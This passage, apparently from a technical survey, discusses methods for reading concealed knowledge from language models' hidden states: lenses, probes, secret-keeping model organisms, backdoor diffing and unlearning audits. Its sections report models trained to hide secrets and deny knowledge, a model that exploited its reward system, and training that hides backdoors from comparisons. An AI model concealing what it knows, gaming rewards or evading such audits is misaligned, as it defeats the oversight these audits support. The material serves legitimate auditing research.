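D(LRE(h)) = D(βWh + b)

This scores every token in the vocabulary. For the same h, the top token should be a capital with the map for capitals and a currency with the map for currencies. The logit lens is the special case in which LRE(h) = h.

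Hernandez and colleagues illustrate the method with the text "Bill Bradley was a". Bradley was a US senator who had earlier played basketball and studied at Princeton. The researchers applied the maps for sports and for universities to the same hidden states. Both maps gave high-probability predictions at Bradley's name, although the text mentions neither sports nor universities.

The lens returns an answer at every layer and position. But the researchers fitted each map on states from the end of a subject's name, so an answer read at "was" or "a" is less trustworthy.

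### Baiting GPT-J into false answers

To test the lens on facts that the model doesn't state, Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that bait GPT-J into a false answer. Some use repetition: they state twice that the capital city of England is Oslo, then leave the same sentence unfinished. Others state the falsehood once and add the instruction "Repeat exactly". There were 11,891 prompts of each type, all about facts that GPT-J would have completed correctly without the distraction. The researchers applied the lens at the last mention of the subject ("England") and checked where the true object ranked:

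| | True object first | In the top two | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition: GPT-J's output | 2% | 33% | 41% |
| Repetition: attribute lens | 54% | 65% | 71% |
| Instruction: GPT-J's output | 3% | 17% | 25% |
| Instruction: attribute lens | 63% | 73% | 78% |

The lens reveals more of these facts than the model's output does. But GPT-J's second-ranked prediction was the true object in 31% of the repetition prompts and 14% of the instruction prompts, so an auditor who could see the model's token probabilities would recover some of these facts without inspecting its internals.

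The lens ranks the true object first about as often here as in the ordinary tests, where the maps' faithfulness averaged 59%. The comparison is rough, because that average gives every relation equal weight. The similar rates suggest that the bait hardly changes the state at "England", even though attention could have carried "Oslo" there from the earlier sentences. The false answer probably enters later, when the model copies it to the final position.

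Each type has more than twice as many prompts as the number of facts that GPT-J answered correctly in the main experiments. Many facts therefore probably appear several times with different false answers, so the sample is less varied than its size implies.

### Why an audit is harder than this test

An auditor could learn that GPT-J associates London with England without using the lens, by asking for England's capital in a fresh prompt, since the researchers kept only facts that GPT-J answers correctly when asked this way. Auditing is harder when a model gives the wrong answer under every prompt or was trained to conceal the right one.

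The test also supplies the subject, "England", and the relation, capitals, so the auditor is missing only the object. The researchers could fit the map for capitals on other capitals that GPT-J states correctly. If a model refused to name any capital, the auditor would have to fit the map on another version of the model or find a prompt that avoids the refusal.

An LRE is also limited because it approximates the model's own computation from subject to answer. If that computation produces the wrong capital even in a neutral prompt, a perfectly faithful LRE will produce the wrong capital too. In the baiting test, the LRE could disagree with the model's output because it came from prompts without the bait.

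A correct answer from the lens might also reflect only a strong association between the subject and the object, and for facts the model hasn't learned, the lens could return a plausible guess. The baiting test can't measure how often that happens, because GPT-J had learned every fact in the test.

### Hidden knowledge as a gap between two rankings

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, studied questions that models often get wrong even without a distraction. They define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank correct answers above plausible wrong ones. For one question and one way of scoring the answers,

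K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer)

An external score may use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score may also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a significantly higher average K than every external one.

The researchers compared three external scores with one internal score. The first external score is the probability that the model generates the answer, and the second is that probability adjusted for the answer's length. The third, P(True), is the probability that the model outputs "yes" when shown a proposed answer and asked whether it is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe, which estimates the probability that the answer is correct from the model's hidden state after the question and answer.

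One of their examples is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, which makes the question harder. For Gemma-2-9B, some of the scores were:

| Candidate | Correct | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
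| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs. The probe ranks the correct answer higher in every pair, so K is 1. But it gives even "Volvo Buses" a probability below 50%, so an auditor using it to classify each answer separately would have rejected all six. A rule that preferred answers containing a word from the question would also have scored 8/8, so this example alone is weak evidence about recall.

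### Answers that the model never generates

The full experiment used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with about 1,700 questions for each. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because each question has one clear answer that is hard to guess. For every question, they sampled 1,000 answers, and added the correct one if the model hadn't produced it. Another language model judged which answers were correct, and a human check found its judgments largely accurate.

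In all 12 combinations of model and relation, the probe had a higher average K than the best external score. The relative gap averaged 40%, but it was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, so these models can often recognise an answer they are unlikely to generate.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the correct answer, the probe ranked it above every wrong one in 9% of questions, although the model had never generated it. In 7.2% of questions, the model also gave that answer a probability below 1%.

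An auditor who relies on sampling can miss an answer in a thousand attempts that the probe would pick out. But the probe found the answer only because the researchers had put it on the list. The model's default answer was correct 21.2% of the time. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy to 23.7%, and accuracy reached 32.0% when the correct answer was always on the list. An auditor who doesn't know the secret has to guess it before the probe can pick it out, whereas the attribute lens can produce an answer from the whole vocabulary.

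However, the probe works for relations where the lens would probably fail, such as spouse and author. The answers to these are people's names, which LREs rarely reproduce. Recognising a name as correct seems to require less information in the hidden state than producing it.

Style could also explain the probe's ranking, because the added answer came from a database while the wrong answers came from the model. A useful control would be to add a false answer that the model also never generated and count how often the probe ranks it first.

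### How a probe differs from an LRE

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer, adjusting its weights until it separated the correct answers from the wrong ones. The matrix of an LRE comes from the model's own derivatives and needs no such training.

That makes it hard for an LRE to contain facts that the model lacks, though its bias can still favour common answers. A probe has more freedom, so it can pick up information that the model's later layers ignore and that a derivative of the output would therefore miss. The main objection to probes is that, because of this freedom, a successful probe may itself have learned the task.

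### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how serious this problem can be. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are arbitrary, the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. They define

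selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The larger probe was barely more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 neurons to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

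The method is still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents selectivity in the same form. However, Belinkov notes in the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) that control tasks suit properties of individual words, and that it's less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. To test a probe for capitals, an auditor could assign each country a random city. If the probe learns these pairs as easily as the real ones, its success on the countries it trained on is no evidence that the model knows their capitals.

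### Held-out subjects

Testing a probe on subjects that weren't in its training data is a more direct safeguard, because memorising Warsaw as the capital of Poland doesn't help it predict the capital of Egypt. The probe can still exploit regularities, such as a common answer or a typical form of name, so the auditor also needs a baseline that doesn't use the hidden states.

Facts can leak between training and test data in less obvious ways. If the training data include the name of one person's spouse, a test question about whom that spouse married covers the same fact. Gekhman and colleagues therefore made sure that no subject of a marriage question in either set was an answer to one in the other.

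They also trained the probe mostly on questions that the model could answer. They used the model's correct default answer as the positive example, then sampled more answers to the same question until they found a wrong one. If the correct answers had come from questions the model knows and the wrong answers from questions it doesn't, the probe could have succeeded by detecting whether the model knows the answer at all, which wouldn't help it choose between two answers to the same question. They explain why their method should help but did not compare it with other ways of training the probe.

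### Causal edits

Neither control shows that the model uses what the probe reads. Belinkov describes an experiment in which a property had the same value in all of a model's training examples, so it was useless for the model's task. A probe could still learn to predict the property from the model's states. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening in the model.

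Hernandez and colleagues made one such intervention by editing subject states, which usually changed the answer as intended. But their edits concerned facts that appear in GPT-J's output. Gekhman and colleagues did not edit hidden states, so their result shows that a linear probe can identify correct answers, but not whether the model ever uses that information.

Whether an auditor needs to show that the model uses a fact depends on the purpose of the audit. A reliable readout may be enough for someone checking whether private data remain in a model, even if the model doesn't use the data. Showing that a fact influences the model's behaviour requires an edit. If the edit makes the model state the fact, the result is still ambiguous, because the edit itself may have supplied the answer.

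### How much is visible in the output

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that much hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. Half did, but the model always answered yes, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe, tested on kinds of argument it hadn't been trained on, gave a valid conclusion a higher score than an invalid one 96.4% of the time.

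The researchers then subtracted the model's logit for "NO" from its logit for "YES". This margin, which requires no training, was higher for a valid conclusion than for an invalid one 88.7% of the time. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 7 and 6, and two invalid ones have margins of 5 and 3. All four are positive, so the model answers "YES" each time, but moving the threshold from 0 to 5.5 makes every answer correct. In the real data, one such correction raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The probe outperformed the margin by 7.6 percentage points in this model but by only 0.8 in the 8-billion-parameter version.

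These results don't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*. K depends only on how the answers to a question rank, so adding the same amount to every answer's margin doesn't change it, and the probe still ranked answers better than P(True) did. Villuri and colleagues also studied logic and navigation puzzles rather than recall. Their warning about simple text features applies more directly. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten such features, including length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes on hidden states. Comparing short answers to the same question, as *Inside-Out* does, reduces this problem but may not remove it.

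A probe for correctness may also detect association instead of truth. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied two types of false answer in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. One type depends heavily on the subject, such as "Chicago" for Barack Obama's birthplace, while the other has little connection to it. In Llama, detection methods scored 0.86 to 0.93 at distinguishing the second type from correct answers, but only 0.48 to 0.69 for the first type, where 0.5 is chance. An auditor who reads "Chicago" from Obama's hidden state could easily mistake a strong association for a stored birthplace.

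### Better questions as an alternative to probes

*Inside-Out* asked each question in only one wording and without letting the model reason first. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that looks hidden. In their tests, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that reasoning-trained models had encoded but couldn't recall directly. For facts the models had not encoded, the figure was only 5 to 20%, so most of the gain probably came from better recall rather than guessing.

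Zorik Gekhman, who led *Inside-Out*, tested this with a partly different team in *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026). They compared two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off. Half of the 2,000 questions concerned the same four relations as before. With up to 100 attempts per question, reasoning let the models find correct answers they otherwise missed, and in some cases it nearly doubled the share of questions with at least one correct answer.

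Part of the benefit came from extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on the four relations was 55.4%, compared with 45.7% without reasoning. Recalling related facts also helped. With reasoning switched off, giving the model a short list of facts from its earlier reasoning, excluding statements that gave away the answer, recovered most of the gain. But when the recalled facts were false, the final answer was more likely to be false too.

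An auditor should therefore try several prompts, with and without reasoning, before concluding that only a probe can recover a fact. These methods help when a model has trouble recalling a fact, but may not help much if it was trained to withhold it.

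## Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers test whether a readout can detect concealed facts by using a model whose secret they already know. They train the model to use some piece of information without ever stating it. They then give an auditor the model's conversations, readings of its hidden states, or both, and count how often the auditor finds the secret.

### A word the model must not say

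In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B to play a game like Taboo. Each copy gave hints about its own secret word, such as "smile", but never said it. The training conversations contained only hints and wrong guesses, so each copy had to infer its word from the hints. It also learned not to confirm a correct guess.

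A model that gives good hints should represent the secret word internally. The researchers applied the logit lens at layer 32 to every position in a reply. They averaged each token's probability over the reply, discarded the tokens the model had written, and guessed the highest-ranked token that remained. In one example, the probability of "smile" peaked between layers 30 and 37.

They also tried a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few feature vectors chosen from a large set (about 16,000 here). Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept. They guessed the word that matched the most active feature.

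Each method had ten attempts per model:

| Method | Found the word at least once | Correct over all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 0% | 0% |
| More elaborate questions | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Another model guesses from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 16.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses | 55% | 35% |

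Both readouts did better than asking the model for the word, but worse than playing the game with it. Cywiński and colleagues give the game result less weight because a model that conceals an objective is unlikely to give hints about it.

The five-guess scores are also less useful than they look, because the auditor still has to pick the right word from the list and can't confirm the choice by asking the model. In addition, the researchers chose layer 32 because the secret words often appeared there, which they could see only because they already knew the words.

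### Three kinds of secret

Later that year, a larger team extended the experiment to other secrets. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model:

- New Taboo models had the secret words "gold", "moon" and "flag".
- Two Gemma models learned to treat every user as a woman or every user as a man, for example when recommending a daily iron intake, while denying that they knew the user's gender.
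- A Llama model with 70 billion parameters learned to follow encoded instructions in the prompt, such as to answer in the style of a telegram, without revealing them.

The auditor was a smaller language model. It knew what kind of secret to look for, saw one exchange at a time, and had one guess, or five for the hidden instruction. Some exchanges began with an ordinary request, such as asking for a hint. Others began with an attempt to make the model reveal its secret, which it usually refused. The table shows some of the results:

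| What the auditor received | Secret word | User's gender | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary requests** | | | |
| The exchange alone | 42% | 52% | 24 |
| With the logit lens | 84% | 68% | 19 |
| With the most similar token vectors | 85% | 56% | 49 |
| With autoencoder feature descriptions | 62% | 85% | 20 |
| **Attempts to extract the secret** | | | |
| The exchange alone | 1% | 50% | 13 |
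| With the logit lens | 4% | 66% | 21 |
| With the most similar token vectors | 3% | 58% | 52 |
| With autoencoder feature descriptions | 1% | 87% | 26 |
| With the best questioning method | 7% | 98% | 97 |

The chance baseline for the gender figures is 50%, since there are only two answers. The instruction figures are similarity scores out of 100 for the best of the five guesses.

Questioning did best in all three columns of the lower half of the table, although 7% is still a low score. The most effective questioning methods had the model continue a text the auditor had begun. The researchers did not run these methods on the ordinary requests, where the readouts did best on the secret word.

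No readout was best for every secret. Feature descriptions worked well for gender, which is a broad concept, while token similarity was best for the instruction. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't tell which readout to trust when the readouts disagree. Token similarity sometimes returned words for both genders when applied to the same model.

In a control test, the auditor received readings from the original model, before it was trained to keep a secret. With logit lens readings, the auditor identified the secret word 19% of the time, compared with 42% from the exchange alone. The useful signal therefore came from the training, and irrelevant tokens misled the auditor.

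Training can also make a secret too easy to read. For an earlier draft, the researchers trained the Taboo and gender models only on material related to the secret, which made the readouts unrealistically effective for the Taboo models. They then added ten times as much unrelated conversation. The 20 models in the first study appear to have been trained on game conversations alone, so their scores may be inflated for the same reason.

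In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried a more flexible readout on the same kinds of model. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about hidden states inserted into its processing. When the models refused to reveal their secret words, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier readout. On the hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59 and the earlier readout 52, both still far below questioning. The researchers had trained the oracle on the hidden states of the original models, but never on those of a model with a secret.

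### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens treats a middle layer as if the remaining layers changed nothing. The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues replaces those layers with an average of their derivatives. Let h(p) be the hidden state at position p after some layer, and z(q) the final state at position q. The lens uses the matrix

J = average of ∂z(q)/∂h(p) over many texts, all positions p, and every q from p onwards

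To read a state h, one computes Jh, normalises it and applies the unembedding. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), the top tokens describe what the state disposes the model to say across contexts, rather than what it will say in the current one.

An LRE is also an average of derivatives, but for a single relation. Rohweder and colleagues point out that the Jacobian lens averages over many kinds of prompt and many output positions, and has no bias term. The auditor can therefore use the same matrix for capitals, sports and every other relation, without any example facts.

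Averaging over many kinds of text understates directions that matter in only a few of them. Suppose that one unit of some direction in the state at "Poland" adds 2 to the score of "Warsaw" when the text asks for a capital, and nothing otherwise. If one text in a hundred asks for a capital, the LRE has a slope of 2 for those texts, but the average derivative is only 0.02. A direction that adds 0.5 to the score of "basketball" in every text has an average derivative of 0.5. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows more generally that the averaging favours directions whose effects persist or grow through the layers and agree across contexts and distances between tokens.

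Many facts may still be readable with the Jacobian lens. Neel Nanda, who led the *Fact Finding* research on athletes, reviewed the lens at Anthropic's request in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*. He argues that a model looks up "basketball" at the end of "Michael Jordan" because the word may be useful later, even though it is unlikely to come next. A lens that includes later positions should therefore detect the word better than the logit lens does. This fits the finding that versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to a single position scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

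### Steering, ablation and swapping

The lens also provides a vector for each token. If u is a token's row in the unembedding, then, leaving normalisation aside, its score is

u · (Jh) = v · h, where v = Jᵀu

Researchers can use v to test whether the model depends on what the lens reads. Steering, described in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026), adds a multiple of v to the hidden state h. Ablation removes the part of h that lies along v. Swapping exchanges one token's vector for another's. According to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), the original tests applied these changes at every position and across a whole band of layers, so they were large interventions.

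Nanda found the swaps in multi-step questions most convincing. A model that completes "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" has to identify France, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. If researchers swap "France" for another country in the middle layers and the answer changes to match, the model was probably using France as an intermediate step.

A simpler explanation is that swapping the country works only because it also partly swaps the capital. This could happen if the vectors for France and Paris are similar, or if they differ by a constant "capital of" vector, like the offsets discussed earlier. If so, swapping "Paris" directly should work at least as well. In the middle layers of Anthropic's model, swapping the intermediate step (here, the country) worked significantly better, which counts against this explanation.

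When Nanda and two colleagues repeated the tests on Qwen 3.6 27B, those on multilingual text and misspellings succeeded, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed. On multi-step facts, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, as the simpler explanation predicts. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and included too many closely related pairs, such as France and Paris. The replication therefore supports the lens as a readout more than it supports this account of recall.

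Nanda is also more cautious about ablations when the model goes on to generate a long answer. Removing a token's vector may only stop the model from writing that word, which changes the rest of the answer.

The same caution applies to *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026), which reports a small test on ordinary facts. Davide and Collovà gave the Italian model Minerva-7B prompts containing falsehoods about 25 facts. When a prompt assumed the falsehood and asked about something else, the model accepted it for 18 of the 25. In some cases the model repeated a falsehood even though the lens still ranked the true answer highly. Ablating the false word's vector in 25 such cases restored the correct answer in 11, while ablating a random direction restored it in none.

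This is good evidence that the model still had those 11 facts. It doesn't show that the model relied on the true word as the lens read it, since blocking one answer may make the model give its next-best one. Vectors taken directly from the unembedding also worked, so the Jacobian wasn't essential. A linear probe distinguished truth from falsehood with 77% accuracy, but ablating the probe's direction restored no answers.

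### What the lens finds and misses

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens on models trained to misbehave. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports that the lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model that exploited flaws in its reward system, and "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed to write malicious code. The readings came from prompts that brought out the behaviour. Nanda considers the first result impressive because many researchers had earlier taken a while to find that model's objective. He adds that such narrow training may make a model constantly represent the subject it was trained on.

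The lens can return only single tokens. Many models split a number such as twenty-two into digits, so the lens can't identify a direction for that number in those models, even if one exists. Nanda also expects many false positives and recommends using the lens to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them.

How well the lens works also depends on the word list. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the lens to predict, before a model began its answer, whether the answer would contain a certain marker. With Anthropic's word list, the median score over four benchmarks was 0.531, where 0.5 is chance. A longer list raised it to 0.717.

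A strong lens reading doesn't necessarily mean a strong influence on the model's answer. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), changing any of three components shifted the lens readout by a similar amount (1.63 to 1.83), but the effect on the model's preference between two answers ranged from 0.35 to 2.56. The lens vectors may also describe only a small part of a representation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that in the original tests, the best 16 lens vectors captured a median of 6 to 7% of the variance of a concept's vector.

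The lens is least accurate in early layers, because a single average matrix has to approximate more non-linear computation there. Yan and colleagues measured the error in Qwen3-8B and found that it shrank towards the output. This could be a problem for facts such as capitals, since editing them worked best in GPT-J's early layers.

### From planted secrets to dormant facts

A Taboo model uses its secret word whenever it gives a hint, and the gender models use their assumption in many ordinary answers. But a model uses the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland only when a text concerns Poland, so an auditor who reads its hidden states during other conversations should find nothing about Warsaw.

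Even a secret the model was trained to keep can be absent from its hidden states. The Taboo auditor's success with the logit lens fell from 84% during the game to 4% when the model refused to reveal the word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse without retrieving its secret. So failing to read out the secret during a refusal is weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

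Facts about a named subject may be easier to read from a model trained to keep a secret. Because of enrichment, the state at "Poland" may contain "Warsaw" even if the model then refuses to say it, much as the attribute lens could still read capitals from prompts that led GPT-J to give false answers. The secret-keeping experiments don't test this, because none of their secrets is a fact about a named subject.

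Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied a case closer to dormant facts. They tested Chinese models whose developers had trained them to avoid or misrepresent subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Over ten replies to each of 90 questions, one Qwen3 model's answers included 26% of the relevant facts, and 73% after further training on honest answers about unrelated subjects. The extra facts must have been in the model already, since the new training data didn't contain them.

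Changing how the questions were asked also helped. However, having the model write the user's side of the conversation, which worked best for the planted secrets, made these models' answers less accurate than ordinary questioning did. A sparse autoencoder revealed little beyond the words already in the text. Linear probes trained on unrelated statements could often detect false replies, which is easier than supplying the missing fact. The researchers had also preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, so these facts were less well hidden than a fact that a model never states.

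Backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only after a certain trigger, are another useful comparison. One way to look for them is to compare a model with its version before the suspicious training. *Diff Mining* (2026) does this by finding the tokens the later model favours more on ordinary text. For the Taboo model whose secret word was "smile", it found related words such as "selfies" and "photographs".

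Petrowitsch and colleagues showed how such a trace can disappear. They trained models to behave like the original whenever the trigger was absent. As a result, the relevant words ranked far down when outputs or hidden states were compared on ordinary text. Comparing the weights with the help of a refined Jacobian lens still ranked a relevant token in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings, but other changes to the training hid the backdoor from weight comparisons.

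These comparisons require a version of the model without the secret. For a fact learned in pretraining, such a version may not exist. If the developer later trained the model to conceal the fact, comparing the model before and after that training could reveal which subject the training concerned, but both versions would contain the fact.

### What the auditor has to know beforehand

All these methods require some advance knowledge, but of different kinds:

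| Method | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Questioning | The kind of secret, and a way to recognise a true answer |
| Logit lens | A prompt that makes the model use the secret, a suitable layer, and a secret that fits in one token |
| Sparse autoencoder | A similar prompt, an autoencoder for that model, and the meaning of its features |
| Activation oracle | A similar prompt, an oracle trained for that model, and the right question |
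| Jacobian lens | A similar prompt, suitable layers, and an idea of which words would be suspicious |
| Comparison with an earlier version | A version from before the model acquired the secret |
| LRE | The subject, the relation, and other facts of the same relation |

The LRE is the hardest method to use if the auditor has no idea what the secret is about, but its output is easier to interpret when the subject and relation are known. If the Jacobian lens shows "Warsaw" and "Kraków" at a person's name, the auditor still has to find out which is the birthplace, which is the current home, and whether either is more than an association.

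## Traces of facts left after unlearning

Auditing a model after unlearning is easier in one way than searching for an unknown secret, because the developer has a list of what the model should have forgotten. The auditor may also have the model from before unlearning and, in experiments, a retain-only model trained without the forgotten data. Several teams have used such models to measure what remains in the hidden states, but their methods detect different things.

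### Unlearning invented authors

Most of these experiments use TOFU, a benchmark for which Maini and colleagues invented 200 authors. It is the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models, according to *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025). The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1, 5 or 10% of the data), and the model should still answer questions about the rest.

The main test looks at how strongly a model prefers right answers to wrong ones. For each question in the forget set,

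R = (average probability of several wrong answers) / (probability of the right answer, reworded)

For example, the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction, and one of the wrong answers is romance. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.06 on average, R is 0.06/0.6, or 0.1. In a model that never trained on Montenegro's details, R should be closer to 1. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's values of R with the retain-only model's. A high p-value means the test found no significant difference between them. With two authors, the test uses only 40 questions, so it can miss a real difference.

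The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the forgotten answers less likely. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage. Other methods train the model to reply "I don't know". When Maini and colleagues tried these methods on Llama-2-7B, forget quality never rose above 0.01 for the smallest forget set. With larger forget sets, the models that reached a high forget quality became unusable.

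Among later methods, NPO treats the answers to be forgotten as examples of bad replies, SimNPO simplifies NPO, and AltPO also trains the model to prefer plausible alternative answers. UNDIAL trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the score of the correct token. RMU instead pushes the hidden states for the text to be forgotten towards a random vector at one layer. Developers can also edit chosen components, such as the MLPs that look up a fact.

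### Deleted answers in the middle layers

An edit can remove an answer from the output but leave it readable inside the model, as Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) showed in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* They took 587 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly and used ROME to change each answer to "dummy", one fact at a time. They applied the logit lens to intermediate layers and collected up to 20 candidate answers per fact. The deleted answer was among the candidates 38% of the time. Collecting 20 answers to reworded prompts, without looking inside the model, recovered the deleted answer 29% of the time.

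Some of the 38% may be lucky guesses. A common answer such as "Spain" could be among 20 candidates even if the model had never learned the fact. How often this happens is hard to measure for a pretrained model like GPT-J, because there is no version of it trained only on the retained data to compare against.

Patil and colleagues also changed the edit to flatten the lens's predictions at intermediate layers. The lens's success rate fell to 2.4%, but reworded prompts still recovered 28% of the answers, so the lens now missed many facts that the model could still state.

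### Information that both models share

In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) compared hidden states before and after unlearning. They tested five methods on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to tell whether a text belonged to the forget set. In Llama, the probes could still do this after all the major methods, even when forget quality suggested the unlearning had worked.

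To measure how much had changed, they used mutual information, the amount by which one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let Y be the label "in the forget set or not", B the original model's hidden state and U the unlearned model's. If half the texts are in the forget set, the uncertainty about Y is 1 bit, and a state that identifies the label perfectly provides the whole bit. Goel and colleagues divide the information as follows:

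information in B about Y = removed + shared

information in U about Y = new + shared

"Removed" is what only the original model's state provides, and "new" is what only the unlearned model's state provides. Suppose B provides 0.9 bits and U provides 0.4, of which 0.3 are shared. Unlearning has then removed 0.6 bits and added 0.1. (A further part, which becomes available only from both states together, plays no role in the audit.)

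The equations don't determine the shared part, so the researchers estimated it. They trained two linear classifiers, one on each model's final-layer states, to predict the label while also agreeing with each other. The better the two can predict under this constraint, the more information the models share. The method gives a lower bound, so a low value can't rule out information in another form or at another layer. The results for Llama on TOFU were:

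| Method | Forget quality | Removed (bits) | Shared (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retraining without the forget set | 1.00 | – | 0.002 |

NPO and RMU have similar forget quality, but NPO leaves three times as much shared information. The removed and shared parts should add up to the same total for every method, because all the methods start from the same original model. The estimated totals instead range from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 for RMU, so small differences between methods mean little.

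### Membership and content

A more basic objection is that the probe detects membership in the forget set, not the content of a fact. Patil and colleagues similarly distinguish extracting a fact from checking whether some text was in the training data. A model trained to answer "I don't know" about Carmen Montenegro has to treat questions about Montenegro differently from those about the retained authors. A probe could detect that difference even if the model retained no trace of the fact that Montenegro's genre was historical fiction. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only membership and leave specific attributes to future research.

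The retrained model should help to rule out such explanations, but its score of 0.002 bits is surprisingly low if the comparison texts concerned retained authors, as in the paper's examples. That model has learned about the retained authors and not the forgotten ones, so a probe should be able to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones. RMU's low score is also surprising, because pushing all forgotten texts towards the same random vector should make them easy to recognise.

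Some evidence suggests that the shared information reflects more than membership. It correlated at 0.45 to 0.71 with the success of two attacks that undo unlearning (further training on harmless text and removing a direction associated with refusal). A standard membership test based on the model's outputs correlated less strongly, at 0.24 to 0.51.

### Patching states into the original model

In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) tested the content of the facts directly. They gave the same question and correct answer to the original model, the retain-only model and the unlearned model. If the answer ended with "Historical Fiction", for example, they replaced the original model's hidden states at one layer, at the positions that predict those words, with the hidden states of one of the other two models. The original model's remaining layers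 then completed the computation, and they measured how far the log-probability of "Historical Fiction" fell.

When the replacement states come from the retain-only model, a large fall means that the original model's states at that layer contain something about the fact that the retain-only model's states lack. Call this fall D_ret. The researchers then repeated the procedure with states from the unlearned model, which gives D_unl. For each layer,

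erased share = D_unl / D_ret, limited to the range from 0 to 1

The Unlearning Depth Score is the average of these shares, weighted by D_ret. It leaves out layers where D_ret is 0.05 or less. A score of 0 means that the original model can still get the fact from the unlearned model's states, and a score of 1 means that those states are no more useful than the retain-only model's. For example, if D_ret is 0.5 and 1.5 at two layers and D_unl is 0.1 and 0.9, the erased shares are 0.2 and 0.6, and the score is

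(0.5 × 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.5

The original model encodes the facts, so its later layers might supply an answer that the inserted states lack, for instance by using the intact state at the author's name. The comparison with the retain-only model largely corrects for this. If the later layers can supply the answer, inserting the retain-only model's states also does little to disrupt it, so the layer where the states are inserted gets little weight.

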